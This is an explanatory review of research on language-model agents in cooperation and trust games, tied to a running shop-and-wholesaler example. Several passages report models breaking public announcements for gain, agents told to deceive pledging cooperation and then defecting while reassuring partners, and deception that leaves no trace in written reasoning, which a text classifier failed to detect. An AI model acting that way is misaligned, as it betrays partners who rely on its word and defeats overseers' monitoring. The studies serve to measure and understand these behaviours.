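Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats "I'll order the cheap dish" as a commitment and responds by ordering cheaply, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as non-binding. Such a mismatch would matter for trade, because one developer's agent might ship goods in reliance on an announcement that another developer's agent doesn't treat as a commitment.

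The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. In the all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish even after the others announced the expensive one, so they were not following announcements there. Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish. A direct test would change only what the other agents announce and check whether Llama's order changes.

The number of agents in the minority may also matter. Two Llamas playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more per round than their partners, a reversal the study does not explain. However, two Llamas playing with three Claudes again did much worse than their partners. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played each other, neither lost out, because both kept ordering the expensive dish.

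One model can also earn more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol Bar game, a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned between $7 and $9 a round while they earned about nothing. Llama agents nearly always stay at home, so they earn about nothing when they play among themselves too. The Claude agent took nothing from them by going to an almost empty bar.

### Who gains from a broken promise

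In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked who benefits when a model breaks its word. They tested nine models in single rounds of the same six games, with three to five players. In the prompt, they told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its real action and a brief reason, so the models did not write their own announcements. They covered every distinct combination of announcements and took each model's most frequent answer out of five.

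On average, the models departed from the announcement 56.6% of the time, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The combinations of announcements include some that no sensible group would make, so these figures do not estimate how often models would break promises in practice. In one example, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has supposedly announced a catch of two, and each of the others has announced four. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything, but if the model catches only one fish, everyone keeps their catch.

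The study divides broken promises into four kinds. The last column shows how often models broke a promise in each way when the game allowed it.

| Kind | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

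Models therefore broke their word much more readily when doing so did not hurt the group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the classification assumes that everyone else keeps their announcements. Suppose the three fishermen each announce two fish. Any one of them could break his word and catch five without destroying the lake, which counts as a win-win. But if all three try this, the total of fifteen destroys the lake and they get nothing, when keeping their word would have given them two each.

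In the ten-round study, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents announced in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma that they would volunteer. None of the agents volunteered in any of the 20 games, so every agent lost $5. If the other announcements had been true, each agent would have been right to leave the job to someone else.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also reports that most models break promises without showing any awareness of it. GPT-5.1 rated the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises, and about half did not mention the announcement. The scores support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws, because only three of the nine models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B) left the announcement out of most of their explanations. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

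### When messages help

Cheap talk looks more useful in other experiments. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played four repeated games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also reached the mutually beneficial outcome more often and earned more. Much of the gain in stability came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched actions almost every round without messages, so the messages may have done more to correct a quirk of these models than to build trust.

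Messages can also help repair cooperation after it breaks down. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma with Gemma 3 12B in which one intended move in ten flipped by accident. When agents without special instructions could send messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. These agents broke only about 1% of their pledges to cooperate. Agents instructed to deceive broke about 84% of theirs and used messages to reassure the partners they were exploiting.

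The figure for uninstructed agents is far below GPT-5.2's 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma. The models and games differ, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap, but it does show that language models don't generally ignore what they have said. An apology with a promise to do better is also uncertain evidence of what a model will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes one exchange in which GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust and both agents then cooperated, and another in which Claude proposed cooperating and then defected.

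### What a private plan reveals

Whether a deviation counts as premeditated or impulsive depends on the private plan, which the model writes on request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this plan may not reflect the computation that produces the choice, and they call their measure self-reported premeditation.

The design may also make plans and actions agree more than they otherwise would. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. The program then shows the model its plan again before the announcement and before the final choice. A model that has just reread "announce cheap, order expensive" may follow it to stay consistent.

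A model's written decision can be a good forecast of what it will do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested three models at poker and found that their actions contradicted their stated decisions less than 2% of the time. The reasoning behind those decisions was less reliable. In about one decision in nine, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stated a rule and plausible inputs, then announced a decision that contradicted the rule, nearly always a more cautious one. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that removing a single sentence from the written reasoning of general-purpose models seldom changed their answers to sentiment and maths questions.

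A model's private reasoning can also fail to reveal a deception. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the deceptive agents' private reasoning, and it did no better than chance at telling which pledges were false. A classifier that read the model's internal activations separated false pledges from sincere ones perfectly. However, only 25 of the 1,261 pledges in the comparison were sincere, and the researchers took the activations at the point where the model declares its move. The classifier may therefore have detected the coming move rather than an intention to deceive. The agent's notes would still be worth reading for the shop's owner, but the absence of any sign of deception in them would not prove that the agent meant to pay.

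### Whether an announcement is a promise

Someone who promises to pay on Friday gives the other person a right to rely on it. But Shi and colleagues treat the announcements in their study as non-binding, and the prompts in the ten-round study never use the word "promise". Each agent is asked for a public message about its intended actions and later for its "ACTUAL action", which leaves room for bluffing. In the one-round study, the models had not made the announcements they were supposed to keep. Both studies also told the models to maximise their own payout, so a model that broke its word was arguably playing the game correctly.

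This objection limits what we can infer about a model's character from the rates, but it is less reassuring to a partner who relies on the model's messages. A wholesaler who ships because of a false message loses the goods whether or not the sender regarded the message as a promise. Agents may also treat agreements as non-binding in less artificial settings, since agents running simulated shops have broken truces with competitors.

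A model's words and actions can also differ without any intent to deceive. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action*, Claude called an option cooperation when the payoffs made it defection. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent lacks the means to keep, for instance because it will no longer be running when it needs to act. If the shop's agent promises to chase a missing refund next week but nothing will restart it then, the remedy is a scheduled task.

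Shi and colleagues propose testing whether the mismatches between models persist once the instructions define what an announcement means. The shop and the wholesaler could likewise agree that "confirmed" commits the sender and "expected" does not. The wholesaler could then compare how often the agent pays on time after each word. If the rates are the same, the wholesaler learns nothing more from "confirmed" than from "expected", even if the agent usually pays.

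## Tests of how models decide whom to trust

The shop's agent also has to decide how much to trust the wholesaler. It can count every delivery, count only some, or accept each invoice without checking. Researchers test such decisions by giving a model a partner whose reliability they control.

### The escape-room game

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had four agents play a game in which checking a teammate costs money and a wrong answer can be fatal. The team needs a four-part password to escape, and each agent knows only the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins and does one of three things in every round:

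- verify a puzzle, which costs one coin and lets the agent solve that puzzle itself;
- volunteer a password, which frees all surviving agents if it is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong;
- pass, with the risk that if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and agents that die get nothing. Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, is a simple program, and Chen chooses in advance which games it gets wrong. The other agents can only infer D's mistakes, for instance when a volunteer dies or when an agent solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer.

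An agent that volunteers without checking risks its life on its teammates' answers, so Chen treats less checking as a sign of more trust. The raw number of checks would be misleading because some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, apparently for all three agents together.

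| Snapshot | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The baseline matters most for GPT-5.4-mini. It checked a reliable partner less than Opus did, but it had never checked much, and its record with D changed its behaviour far less. Four model snapshots cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

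Most models checked more when D had failed once, which would not happen if models with memory had simply learned that checks use a lot of resources. However, the measure counts checks on every teammate, so a model that checks less may have come to trust the whole team rather than D in particular.

The samples are small. Chen ran the reliable-partner condition five times per snapshot and each pattern of failures ten times. The drop is statistically significant for the four large snapshots. For GPT-5.4-mini, the paper describes the drop as significant in one place and not significant in another.

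### Losing and regaining trust

After D failed in the first game, the share of checks aimed at D rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two Claude snapshots, it stayed at about a quarter, the share expected if checks were spread evenly. Opus checked the whole team more, including teammates who had never failed. An agent that behaves this way might respond to one supplier's short delivery by counting every supplier's goods. Sonnet checked about as much as it did with a reliable partner.

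D's failures had a clearer effect when they followed three reliable games. After those games, two failures in a row raised Opus's average number of checks from 1.33 to 2.51 and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87.

Chen finds that models regain trust more slowly than they first form it, and compares this with people's tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. But a sensible agent would also regain trust more slowly. An agent that volunteers without checking D's answer keeps four coins if D is right and none if D is wrong, while one that checks first is certain to keep three. Skipping the check is therefore better when D's chance of failure is below one in four. Under the uniform prior used earlier for deliveries, the chance falls below that level after three games without a failure. If D fails in the first game but not again, it takes seven games, including the first. The calculation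 assumes that the other answers are right and that no teammate does the checking instead.

Counting failures alone does not explain another of Chen's results. D failed in games 1 and 2 under one schedule and in games 1 and 5 under another. Excluding the games in which D failed, Sonnet aimed an average of 57% of its checks at D under the first schedule and 24% under the second, and Opus aimed 53% and 37%. Over the same games, an agent that only counted failures would estimate D's failure rate at an average of 42% under the first schedule and 39% under the second, so it would treat D almost the same way under both.

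Chen suggests that the agents' memory is the cause. They carry a running written summary from game to game, and two failures in a row may lead an agent to conclude that D is unreliable, while two scattered failures may not. The study does not test this explanation. The Claude models did nearly the same amount of checking under both schedules, so the damage came from whom they checked.

The effect of D's earlier good conduct varied by model. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D when the two failures had followed three good games, compared with 55% when the failures had come first. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed more of their checks at D when the failures had come after the good games (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini). These differences are tentative because each schedule had only ten runs.

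### Why the most suspicious model did worst

Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 0.69 to 1.17 coins per agent per game, depending on D's schedule, while GPT-5.1 earned 2.60 to 3.80. Across the schedules with failures, 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Flash's agents kept checking and seldom volunteered, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Misplaced trust was almost never the cause.

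This result depends on the rules. Delay leads to death in this game, so a model that cannot settle on an answer will do badly. If a wrong password killed the whole team and waiting carried no penalty, constant checking might win. Failing to volunteer also doesn't always mean distrust, because the volunteer alone bears the risk while everyone shares the benefit.

Forming trust was not necessary for a good score either. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4-mini earned 3.44 coins, more than Opus (3.39) or Sonnet (3.08), because it checked little from the start. When the partner failed, its score fell to between 2.09 and 2.54 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 3.79 to between 1.86 and 2.57, while Sonnet's stayed between 2.40 and 2.86. A shop with a dependable wholesaler might therefore do best with a different model than a shop with an erratic one.

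### Apologies and repayment

D never apologises or explains itself, but a real wholesaler would. *From Apology to Action* tests whether words help restore cooperation between two copies of a model. The prompt describes a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma as if it had just been played. Both agents decide whether to apologise, see each other's messages, and then choose their next moves.

After defecting against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents almost always apologised and then cooperated (96% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini). The partners they had defected against cooperated in only 66% and 46% of cases, so the partners often withheld cooperation from an agent that was about to cooperate. They may have doubted the apology, or believed it and retaliated anyway, as a tit-for-tat strategy would. After mutual defection, both agents nearly always returned to cooperation.

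Partners had better reason to doubt Mistral Large 3, which cooperated only 48% of the time after defecting and apologising. An apology helps partners predict cooperation only if the model sometimes defects without apologising, as Claude Opus 4.8 did. It cooperated in 73% of the cases where it had apologised and 41% of those where it had not.

In a second experiment, an agent could back its apology by taking over some of the other agent's penalty points. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after defecting while the other cooperated, but not when Claude and Mistral did. The agents chose whether to take over points, so the experiment can't show that doing so restored cooperation.

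### Scenarios with a computable best choice

Chen's game shows that many models respond to a partner's record, but it does not show whether they respond by the right amount. Chu and Huang's 324 fully specified scenarios, each with three decisions in a row, can show both.

In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs. The first and third are of type X and the second is of type Y. For the shop, X could be chilled goods and Y dry goods. For each job, the model can either delegate to its partner for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner.

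| Job | Loss if the partner fails | Price of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (type X) | 4 | 1.80 |
| 2 (type Y) | 8 | 2.60 |
| 3 (type X) | 12 | 3.50 |

The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of job and is otherwise weak. Its quality at one type is unrelated to its quality at the other. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's quality at type X to good or weak, with equal probability.

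The partner's overall chance of success on the first job is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. Delegating therefore has an expected loss of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, which is less than the backup's 1.80.

If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the possible reset then lowers it to 72.5%. Its chance of success on the third job is then 73.5%, so the expected loss from delegating that job is 3.18, which is less than the 3.50 price of the backup. If the partner fails the first job, its chance of success on the third is only 51%. The expected loss from delegating is then 5.88, so the model should buy the backup.

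Job 2 is also worth delegating, since the expected loss is 2.24 with delegation and 2.60 without it. Its outcome gives no information about type X, so a model that buys the backup for job 3 because the partner failed at job 2 has reacted to irrelevant evidence.

Delegating the first job also gives the model information about the partner. If the model uses the backup for that job, it learns nothing about the partner and should pay 3.50 for the third job. If it delegates, it can use the result to decide how to handle the third job, which then costs 3.27 on average. This saves 0.23, which, added to the 0.68 saved on the first job, makes delegation cheaper by 0.91 over the whole scenario.

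### Typical errors

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. The table's third column covers 32 scenarios in which buying a test at the start was a mistake, and its last column covers 15 in which the model should have accepted a slightly worse first job to learn about its partner.

| Model | Best at all three stages | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Tests with no possible benefit | Chose to learn (of 15) |
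|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 3 |

The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen depend partly on answer format, because an unreadable answer ended the scenario. DeepSeek's mistakes caused only small losses, and its decisions had the second-lowest expected loss, after Sol's.

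The models bought 108 needless tests, and 61 of them would have been useless even if free, because no possible result would have changed what the model did next. For example, suppose the shop's agent will keep its wholesaler as long as at least half the deliveries are complete, and the true share is already known to be between 80% and 95%. A test would make the estimate more precise, but the agent would keep the wholesaler whatever the result.

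Other tests had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by 0.046 on average. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Haiku did in 8 of 42 cases, so a general instruction to check less would not fix the problem.

Sonnet showed a different weakness in the 15 learning scenarios. In one of them, a model can either rely on one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the model then learns only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Yet in seven matched scenarios where similar information came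 from an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time. It seems to look for information when an option is labelled as a check and to overlook information it could get from ordinary work.

When models could pay to improve one of two contributions, they sometimes picked the wrong one. In an assembly task, support would raise the first contribution's chance of success from 55% to 77.5% and the second's from 69% to 84.75%. Sonnet supported the first, which had the larger gain, but the second mattered more for the later jobs. Supporting the second would have made the total cost 12.39 instead of 14.31.

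In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that the partner was good or weak, given everything observed so far. This improved their decisions only slightly. Haiku corrected six decisions but got five others wrong that it had previously got right, and Luna corrected four but made three new errors. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing an action, even when the model has the correct probabilities.

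### Reacting to evidence and reacting correctly

Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek all changed their action in those 31 pairs and kept it in the other five. But Gemini chose the best action for both histories in only 35 pairs, DeepSeek in 34 and Sonnet in 31.

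In one pair, for example, a partner works under a basic contract, and its work either passes or fails a quality check. After a pass, the model should keep the basic contract, and after a failure it should pay more for a contract that rewards good performance. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to buy more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they bought too much in both cases.

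A model's reaction to a failure therefore shows that it noticed the failure and that its behavior depends on its partner's, but it does not show whether the reaction was worthwhile. Likewise, the drop in checking that Chen measured does not show whether checking less was worthwhile, because an agent can stop checking too soon.

Sol's score was near-perfect, but the prompts told it how reliable the partner was likely to be and the penalty for each error. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such warnings. A model had to question several colleagues, each with private records, to find out whether any of three candidates met a set of conditions. In one version, a colleague's first reply was plausible but concerned the wrong place, period or measure, such as a clearance for April when the task required March.

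With dependable colleagues, Sol was right in 98.7% of the 1,000 tasks, but with one such reply its accuracy fell to 45.8%. In more than half of these tasks, it never asked for a correction. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 90.7%. Weighing stated odds is evidently a separate skill from noticing that an answer doesn't fit the question. The shop's agent needs to notice this when the wholesaler sends last month's statement by mistake.

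A model can also recognise a reliable partner but fail to use that knowledge. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that leading models could identify the most reliable of several peers from past answers more than 85% of the time. They also trained two small models on questions where one peer had always been right and the other always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles so that the reliable one gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy fell by at most 11 percentage points and rose in three of eight comparisons.

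When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50% in every comparison, so the models were relying heavily on what their peers had just said. Ignoring the record could have been good judgement if the models had worked out the answers themselves.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. The model first judges each peer in writing from the record alone, then receives the new question and the peers' answers. In a test where three of four peers gave subtly wrong answers, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one set of 90 questions from 84.4% to 97.8%. But when the researchers swapped the peers' roles, Gemini's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. A strategist like the wholesaler described earlier could exploit this reliance on the record.

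### Trust before any record exists

On the first Monday, the shop's agent has no deliveries to judge by, so it has to start from a general expectation. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and Chen (2024) found that models generally send money in trust games, and that GPT-4 behaved much like people.

Yan and colleagues measured what share of the money 20 models expect a trustee to return in the trust game. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the trustee would return next time. A program then generated five new exchanges from that answer, and the model, seeing only these, answered again. Suppose the first five exchanges show trustees returning 90%, but the model expected about 40% before seeing them. It might answer 75%, then 62% after seeing exchanges generated from 75%, with later answers moving closer to 40%. After enough repetitions,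 the answers no longer depend on the first exchanges and reflect the model's original expectation. Each model went through 270 chains of 30 steps.

GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to what people return, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. Qwen2.5-72B's answers clustered around two values, as if it were predicting the behavior of two kinds of player.

In response to the prompt, the model forecasts what other players will do, which may differ from what it would do itself. Yan and colleagues tested whether the two match by having GPT-4.1 play as trustee. Predictions based on its measured expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with its actual returns, compared with 0.79 for predictions that started from a uniform prior. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the exchange the model had just seen.

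A description of the first player changed GPT-4.1's forecast considerably. The researchers described this player, the trustor, as high or low in competence and in warmth, meaning good intentions towards others.

| Trustor | Share GPT-4.1 expected the trustee to return |
|---|---|
| Neither warm nor competent | 18.4% |
| Competent only | 20.1% |
| Warm only | 34.5% |
| Warm and competent | 44.8% |

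A trustor breaks even at one third, so GPT-4.1 in effect predicted that cold people would lose money by trusting others, no matter how able they were. If a model acts on such predictions, it may treat a wholesaler who writes friendly emails better than a brusque one with the same record.

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared how models and people judge someone they might have to rely on. Both made more favourable decisions about someone with higher competence and integrity. People tended to merge these qualities into one impression of a good person, whereas models treated them more separately and reacted more extremely. The models also had stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people, so a model could trust a new supplier less for reasons unrelated to its deliveries.

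*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) looks for trust in a model's internal activations instead of in its choices. The researchers had GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021, process short stories about two colleagues. In half of the stories one colleague trusted the other, and in the rest she did not. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets as a direction representing trust. They found directions for related concepts, such as competence and honesty, in the same way and measured how similar each was to the trust direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

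The researchers then compared five human theories of trust by averaging the scores of the concepts in each. The theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone, which treats trust as a set of beliefs about a partner's competence, willingness and predictability, scored highest at 0.73. The theory of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable, scored lowest at 0.45. Without two of its concepts, benevolence (−0.14) and willingness to take a risk (−0.85), its average would be 0.72. The ranking depends heavily on which concepts the researchers assign to each theory. They did not connect the directions to any decision, and the model is too old and small to support many conclusions about current systems.

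### How training changes whom a model trusts

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show in *Social Priors* that training a model on text about other people can change its starting expectations. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

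The copies then played the trust game with $10 and saw a record of ten earlier exchanges between their partner and other players. In some trials, a random device rather than a person decided how much to return. The table shows the average amount the copies sent.

| Partner and record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, good record | $8.60 | $7.30 |
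| User of an AI assistant, good record | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, good record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, bad record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, bad record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The second copy distrusted people, most of all the group its training text had described. When the partner was an AI user with a good record, both copies predicted that sending $10 would return about $15, but the second sent only $3.70. Like GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, it made a reasonable prediction but did not act on it.

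Neither kind of training produced calibrated trust. A partner with a bad record returns little, so a player who cares about its own money should send almost nothing, whether a person or a device decides how much to return. The second copy sent almost nothing to people but most of its money to the device. The first copy was more generous after more evidence of exploitation, sending a person nothing after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten.

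The suspicion carried over to ordinary work. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. It also behaved worse in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and can keep fishing indefinitely if they limit their catches. Groups made up only of the original model lasted the full 12 months. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one of the five agents with the copy trained on exploitative users, all 15 groups ran out of fish, after 3.7 months on average. When the replacement was the copy trained on helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

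To check whether gloomy text in general has this effect, the researchers tried training on stories of undeserved misfortune, which did not produce the same beliefs or suspicion of users. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed a similar gap when the partner was a stranger, sending $3.40 after the helpful text and $1.10 after the exploitative text. It did not reproduce every detail of the results with the random device.

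Real training data would not describe users so uniformly, but a small amount of such text was enough to change the model's stated beliefs. When descriptions of users as exploitative made up 1% of the training text, Qwen endorsed that view of AI users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. The amount Qwen sent a stranger did not track the share of these descriptions as closely. It sent $4.38 after training on the 1% mixture and $3.51 after training on these descriptions alone.

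## Experiments with people: cooperation with a partner known to be an AI

The wholesaler is a person, and may treat the shop's agent worse than they would treat a human buyer, before the agent has done anything to deserve it. Experiments have often found a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine than with a person (*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, 2026). According to Anwar and Georgalos, the penalty is clearest in one-shot games without communication, and longer dealings or repeated conversation may change it.

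### Expecting cooperation but not returning it

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to cheat them, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people to separate these explanations. They told each participant whether the partner was a person or an AI, and asked most of them to predict the partner's move. The AI, which was not a language model, cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

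The most informative experiment was a trust game in which the first player could either stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then share, which gave each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. First players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted people (78% and 74%). But 75% of second players shared with a person who had trusted them, while only 34% shared with an AI that had done the same.

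Doubts about whether the AI would cooperate can't explain that gap, because the second player already knew that the first had cooperated. The second players also hadn't expected less cooperation from the AI, since 83% of them had predicted that the AI would cooperate and 79% had predicted that a person would. For the shop, the closest equivalent to cooperating first is paying in advance. On this evidence, if a buyer pays on Monday for 100 cans to be delivered on Thursday, an AI agent is more likely than a human to receive only 90.

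In another game, the partner took a risk to benefit the participant, with nothing to gain for itself. The participant then chose whether to split four stars, worth 50 cents each, equally with the partner or keep them all. When the partner was human, 43% of participants chose the equal split, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Participants who kept all the stars felt significantly less guilty if their partner had been an AI.

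### When ChatGPT decides for a paid person

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with 2,905 players and another 647 people who rated decisions. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received whatever that decision earned. The researchers kept a real person's earnings at stake because taking points from a program, which has no use for them, may seem harmless. In most versions of the experiment, the other player made two choices, one that applied if the partner decided in person and one that applied if ChatGPT decided.

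The table gives average choices for the roughly 1,900 people who made decisions for both cases. In this trust game, senders could give either 2 units of money or nothing, and the experimenters again tripled the amount. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 10 units, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they pick the same word out of five.

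| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Send money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned to a sender, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most common word in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the Ultimatum Game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The differences are consistent but mostly small. When ChatGPT had made the decision, the average profit of a sender who gave up 2 units fell from 0.55 to 0.35 units.

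Whether this caution made sense depended on the game. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so people who expected less cooperation from it were wrong. In the trust game, however, it returned little of what it received, so people were right to send it money less often. They got no feedback between games, so they could not learn from earlier games when to be cautious. The model was an early version of ChatGPT, from January 2023.

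Dvorak and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT better represent the person it was deciding for. Some participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as a person with those preferences would. Neither this nor previous experience with ChatGPT reduced the penalty.

The penalty may be larger when the partner chooses to delegate to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of how much people's choices raised payoffs. This index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random, and from 0.71 to 0.63 when the partner chose to hand over the decision. People may have rewarded partners who chose to decide for themselves, though the study did not test this difference directly.

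### When people cannot tell

In a third version, partners could delegate secretly, and the other player made a single choice without knowing who would decide. The index was then 0.71, no lower than the 0.69 for partners known to be deciding in person. When unsure, then, players acted as if they were dealing with a person, even though they said they expected others to delegate. Partners in fact delegated 41% of decisions.

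This gives the shop an incentive to hide its agent, because it could get better treatment that way. Dvorak and colleagues found that people delegated slightly more often when they could do so secretly (41% against 38%). A wholesaler would also find it hard to detect an agent from its decisions alone. When raters tried to tell a human decision from one by ChatGPT, they did better than chance in only one of five games, the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they could also read written reasons, they did better than chance in four of the five. But concealment may harm other people. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can no longer be sure they are dealing with a human may start to exploit humans more too.

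People may cooperate less merely because others might be taking advice from an AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people in Bonn play a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. They barred 161 participants from using AI. They told 81 of them that the same rule applied to the whole group, and the other 80 that some members might be using AI.

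Average contributions were 9.53 tokens in the first condition and 22% lower, at 7.39, in the second. (The paper reports 29%, which is how much higher the first figure is than the second.) The evidence for this difference is borderline, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.042 that would roughly double in a two-sided test.

Participants then played a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. Average effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4 when other players might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI advice would help, because a player who reasons well can see that everyone gains if all choose high effort.

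In the public goods game, participants' forecasts of what others would contribute barely changed, from 7.8 tokens to 7.3, but the amount they thought others would consider appropriate fell clearly, from 8.6 to 6.6. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI, rating their closeness at 5 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 in the other group. A weaker sense of obligation may therefore explain their reluctance to contribute better than an expectation that others would free-ride.

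How cautious they should have been depends on which AI the others consulted. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two models 100 times for advice on the public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 cases and nothing in 43.

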